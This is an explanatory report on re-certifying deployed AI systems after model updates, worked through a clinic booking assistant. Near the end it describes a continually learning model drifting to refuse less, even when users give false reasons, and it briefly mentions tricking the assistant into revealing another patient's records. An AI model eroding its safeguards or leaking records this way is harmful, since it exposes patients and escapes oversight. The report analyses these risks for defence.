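The researchers could reduce leakage by training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on ordinary prompts. They could then certify that fewer than 5% of decisions outside the boundary had changed, using a few hundred to a few thousand prompts and no human marking. This worked for multiple-choice decisions but not for open-ended chat. Processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat answers, so no update could pass.

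### Evidence that expires

Under other recent proposals, the evidence would expire when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each certificate name the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the model, and define which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the level of assurance would drop automatically. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) likewise argues that a change of model should trigger a new fairness audit, and that every response should identify the version that produced it.

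Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) generally agreed that a fixed schedule alone is a poor way to decide when to review a risk tier. A yearly review comes too late when a model changes every two months, and it wastes work when nothing has changed. A time limit is still a useful backup for changes that nobody notices.

When the underlying model changes, a company can often reuse its task definitions, its scoring rules and its evidence about unchanged parts of the system, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026). Only claims about the model's outputs need new evidence, so a second test is much cheaper than the first.

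*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar rule for US government agencies. If a model update significantly affected outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned, the agency would have to give notice, revise its file on the system and explain the expected effect. Minor adjustments would be exempt. This exemption raises the same difficulty as the EU's definition, so this rule also needs a quick test that applies to every update.

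### Proof of which model answered

All of these proposals work better if a customer can check which model produced an answer, but reading the answers is often not enough to tell. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish four models' answers from those of compressed copies of those models, and the programs did no better than guessing.

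*Attestation* is a signed statement from a computer's hardware about the software it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it in three steps:

1. The supplier loads an encrypted model into the sealed environment, and an auditor loads an encrypted test.
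2. The environment runs the test and publishes the result, together with hashes that identify the model and the test.
3. When a customer later asks a question, the answer comes with a signature that links it to the audited model and its result.

The supplier doesn't have to reveal its weights, nor the auditor the questions. But the prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, so a 100-token answer would take almost a minute. It also cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The researchers expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about fivefold, which a hospital might accept but a furniture shop probably wouldn't.

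It matters what the signature covers. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) checks the weights, the configuration and the program that splits text into tokens before it loads a model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also ties the system prompt to each answer. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a lighter method that proves only that a particular answer belongs to a particular request, and states that it doesn't prove which weights the supplier used.

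Even the strongest of these methods proves only that the model has not changed. A signed answer can still be dangerous, and a filter that runs outside the sealed environment can change without affecting the signature.

### An illustrative scheme

The following illustrative scheme combines parts of these proposals. No regulator uses it, and another board could reasonably choose different numbers.

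Severity, authority and exposure determine the tier, and maturity never lowers it. A system with a good record receives a *maturity credit*, which reduces how much new test evidence the board requires. The credit applies to one named configuration, meaning a specific model snapshot with its standing instructions, filters, retrieval, tools and permissions. If a product calls several models, the configuration lists each of them.

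| Score | Severity of the worst plausible error | Authority | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or a small loss | Gives information | Trained staff |
| 2 | Harm that people can put right | Takes actions that staff can undo | One organisation's customers or patients |
| 3 | Death or lasting injury | Takes irreversible actions or opens confidential data | The general public on a large scale |

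A system is in the low tier if none of its scores is 3, in the high tier if severity and at least one other score are 3, and in the medium tier otherwise. A system that could cause a death is therefore always in at least the medium tier, however long the product has run.

These scores have precedents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises a system's tier if it acts with little supervision or works in a field where errors have serious consequences. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) averages up to twelve scores, each from 1 to 3, but also keeps the highest. The average alone can hide a high score, since a system with eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 averages only 1.17.

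| Tier | Always required | Tests for a new configuration | What the maturity credit saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A log of changes; a monthly sample of conversations | Routine tasks | Yearly repeat of the tests |
| Medium | Also a change monitor, a fallback and human review of dangerous subjects | Also several hundred cases for each serious harm | Most of the yearly repeat |
| High | Also human approval of irreversible actions | Also attacks by people outside the team | Part of the yearly repeat |

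To earn the credit, a configuration must run for six months, and staff must check at least 600 conversations without finding a serious error. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of serious errors below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The credit never reduces monitoring.

The credit lapses if any part of the configuration changes, a monitor detects a lasting shift, a serious incident occurs or a time limit runs out. If the change affects severity, authority or exposure, the board also decides the tier again.

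The furniture shop's chatbot would be in the medium tier because it answers questions about fixing bookcases to walls. It would drop to the low tier if the shop sent all such questions to an employee, but not if it simply ran for another three years without an incident.

### A clinic's appointment assistant

Suppose a clinic's website has an assistant that books appointments for registered patients. Four events change what the clinic knows about the assistant or what the assistant can do.

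| Event | Severity, authority, exposure | Tier | Maturity credit | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quiet years on fixed rules | 2, 2, 2 | Low | Full | Monthly sample; a test whenever staff edit a rule |
| A language model added | 3, 2, 2 | Medium | None for the model | 860 test messages; a nurse reads every message about symptoms |
| The alias re-pointed | 3, 2, 2 | Medium | None | The same test on the new model |
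| Access to patient records granted | 3, 3, 2 | High | None | Renewed tests, outside attacks and strict limits on access |

At first, the assistant follows fixed rules. Patients choose a routine appointment from a menu, and the assistant tells anyone with an urgent problem to phone. The worst plausible error is a lost booking, which staff can correct. The program hasn't changed, so its three years of use are good evidence of how reliable it is, if someone checked enough bookings.

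The clinic then lets patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and a language model decides how soon they need to be seen. The new assistant could book a routine appointment for someone having a heart attack. The booking database's track record still applies because the database works as before, but the old assistant never judged symptoms, so its record provides no evidence about this danger.

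The clinic writes 860 realistic messages, and its doctors decide the right response to each. The model makes four serious errors, a rate of about 0.5%, though the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The clinic accepts this error rate only because a nurse reads every message about symptoms within the hour.

Some months later, the supplier points the alias to a new snapshot. Facchini records an example from 8 October 2026, when Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the change wasn't apparent from the model's answers. The clinic's tier stays the same, because the assistant can do exactly what it could do before. But the evidence for the old model no longer applies, so the clinic goes back to the menus until it has tested the new one. The menus are a mature technology, and they are very useful here as a fallback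 that the clinic controls.

Finally, the clinic lets the assistant read patients' records to take their medical history into account. The model and its error rate may not have changed, but somebody could now trick the assistant into revealing another patient's diagnosis, and nobody could make it secret again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots, where a minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change in authority or exposure to hazards may require re-evaluating the system.

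The clinic should check each patient's identity with ordinary software rather than the model, and have the database release only that patient's record. It could also avoid the high tier by giving the model a short, nurse-approved list of relevant conditions instead of access to the records.

### What 860 cases can show

The number 860 comes from a standard formula for comparing two error rates. Suppose the old model makes serious errors in a share p₁ of cases, and the clinic wants to detect a rise to p₂. With p̄ as the average of the two, the number of cases needed for each version is

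n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a test of two equally good models would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect the rise four times in five. For a rise from 0.5% to 2%, the result is 0.1935/0.000225, or about 860. A correction for the small number of errors raises it to about 990. If the clinic tested only for a rise, it would need about 680 before that correction.

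At two minutes a case, marking 860 answers takes just under four working days. The clinic already has the old model's results, so it does this marking only once per swap. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to reduce the work further. When both models make the same decision about a message, marking it can't show which model is better, so a person needs to mark only the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, updates that needed human marking took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people marked cases regardless of agreement.

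If the clinic's two models disagreed on 10% of the messages, staff would have 86 new decisions to mark, which would take about three hours. This marking would check only the decisions about urgency. A model could book the right appointment but also give dangerous advice about medicines, so someone would still have to read a sample of the full answers.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the new model performs as well as the old one. The old model made four serious errors, so the new one would have to make about 12 before the difference became statistically significant. A model that made ten would pass, despite making two and a half times as many errors as the old one. The clinic should therefore also set an absolute limit, such as rejecting any model that makes more than six serious errors.

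Testing for rare harms requires far more cases. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 cases per version, and detecting a rise from 0.005% to 0.02% takes about 87,000, which is more than any clinic will mark. For rare and severe harms, limiting what the assistant can do is a better safeguard than testing, so a good test result can't lower the tier.

### Tests that people learn to pass

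If the clinic uses the same 860 messages after every swap, its programmers will gradually adjust the assistant's instructions until it handles those messages well. The assistant may then pass without having improved for patients. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this weakness in any scheme based on thresholds and suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private tests. The clinic could replace a quarter of its messages each time and hide the new ones from its programmers. It would also have to run the new messages on the old model, which is possible only while the old snapshot is available.

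A fixed measure can also miss a problem that shifts from one decision to another. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Among founders who got funding, those from elite universities received about €30,400 more than the others with DeepSeek's older model, and €9,400 more with its successor. But the gap between the two groups' chances of getting funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

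### Too many alarms and too little notice

A cheap monitor lets the clinic avoid running the full test on a schedule. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with their token-probability method cost 14 cents a year. But an hourly check at 5% significance would raise about 440 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They intend these alarms to prompt closer investigation.

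After an alarm, the clinic could run 50 messages the same day and start the full test if any important decision changed. It must also avoid checking the full test's results after every batch and stopping as soon as they look bad, because repeated checks produce more false alarms. Balachandran's method does allow continuous checking.

Some suppliers will disclose nothing. Facchini examined the public documents of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Under the scheme, credit therefore expires quickly when the clinic can't verify the configuration. If credit expires after three months, the clinic would spend about 14 working days a year on full tests, compared with about three if it had a reliable monitor and its model changed at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed. That difference gives the clinic a reason to pay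 more for a supplier that provides notice or proof.

Security fixes need a faster route. If attackers are already using a flaw to read patients' records, four days of testing before the repair would be reckless. The clinic should install the fix at once, keep the assistant's permissions as narrow as possible and finish the tests within a week. This exception should cover only changes that close a specific flaw and add no features, to prevent abuse. The clinic should also be careful about going back to the previous version, since that would reopen the flaw.

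### Pinning, staged release and rollback

The clinic could have avoided the re-pointed alias by pinning a snapshot. Pinning is usually worthwhile, but Facchini calls it "necessary but not sufficient". Given identical prompts, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others on average in September 2025, and about €13,000 more a year later. The overall pattern of the model's preferences also differed significantly between the two runs.

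The cause is unknown. Facchini didn't repeat the tests often enough to measure normal variation between runs, but a repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same result, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

*AI Assurance* (2026) reports that suppliers also retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, and advises treating a change of model as a full release. OpenAI normally promises six months' notice, but according to Facchini, it announced the end of that GPT-4.1 snapshot only three months ahead. A clinic that waits for the notice may have to rewrite and test its instructions in a hurry, so it is safer to start testing a successor when it comes out.

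In a *staged release*, a few users get the new model first. Suppose 100 patients a day describe symptoms, and the new model makes serious errors in 2% of cases. It would make two serious errors a day if every patient got it, but only one every ten days if 5% of them did. The staged release greatly limits the harm. A supplier with millions of users would also discover the fault this way within minutes, but such a small clinic would discover it slowly, so a staged release can't replace the 860 messages.

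*Rollback*, or returning to the earlier version, works only if that version is still compatible with the clinic's other software, so the clinic should practise it before a release. If the supplier has withdrawn the earlier version, the clinic can only go back to using the menus.

Staying on an old version also carries risk. If a new model makes serious errors in 0.25% of cases and the old one in 0.5%, the old one makes about one extra serious error every four days. Delaying the upgrade for a four-day test therefore leads to about one extra error, while refusing to upgrade for six months leads to about 45, though the nurse should catch most of them.

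### Models that anyone can change, and models that keep learning

With an open-weight model, the clinic can run its own copy and check its hash, so no supplier can replace it unnoticed. But the clinic then has to keep the system secure, and nobody will warn it about newly discovered weaknesses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that an evaluation of the original doesn't transfer to versions that others have fine-tuned and published. If the clinic downloads a version "improved for medicine", it should treat that version as a new model, even if the name is mostly the same.

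Some future models may keep changing their weights as they learn from users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could weaken a safeguard without any attack. Suppose users often object when a model refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason for asking. A model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less often, including when the reason a user gives is false.

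The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It considers none of these measures fully developed, and in January 2026 it wrote that such learning was not yet happening at scale in the leading models. Under the illustrative scheme, a model that changed after every conversation would never qualify for maturity credit, because no configuration would last six months. The clinic could instead collect the corrections, train a new version twice a year, and test it before any patient used it.
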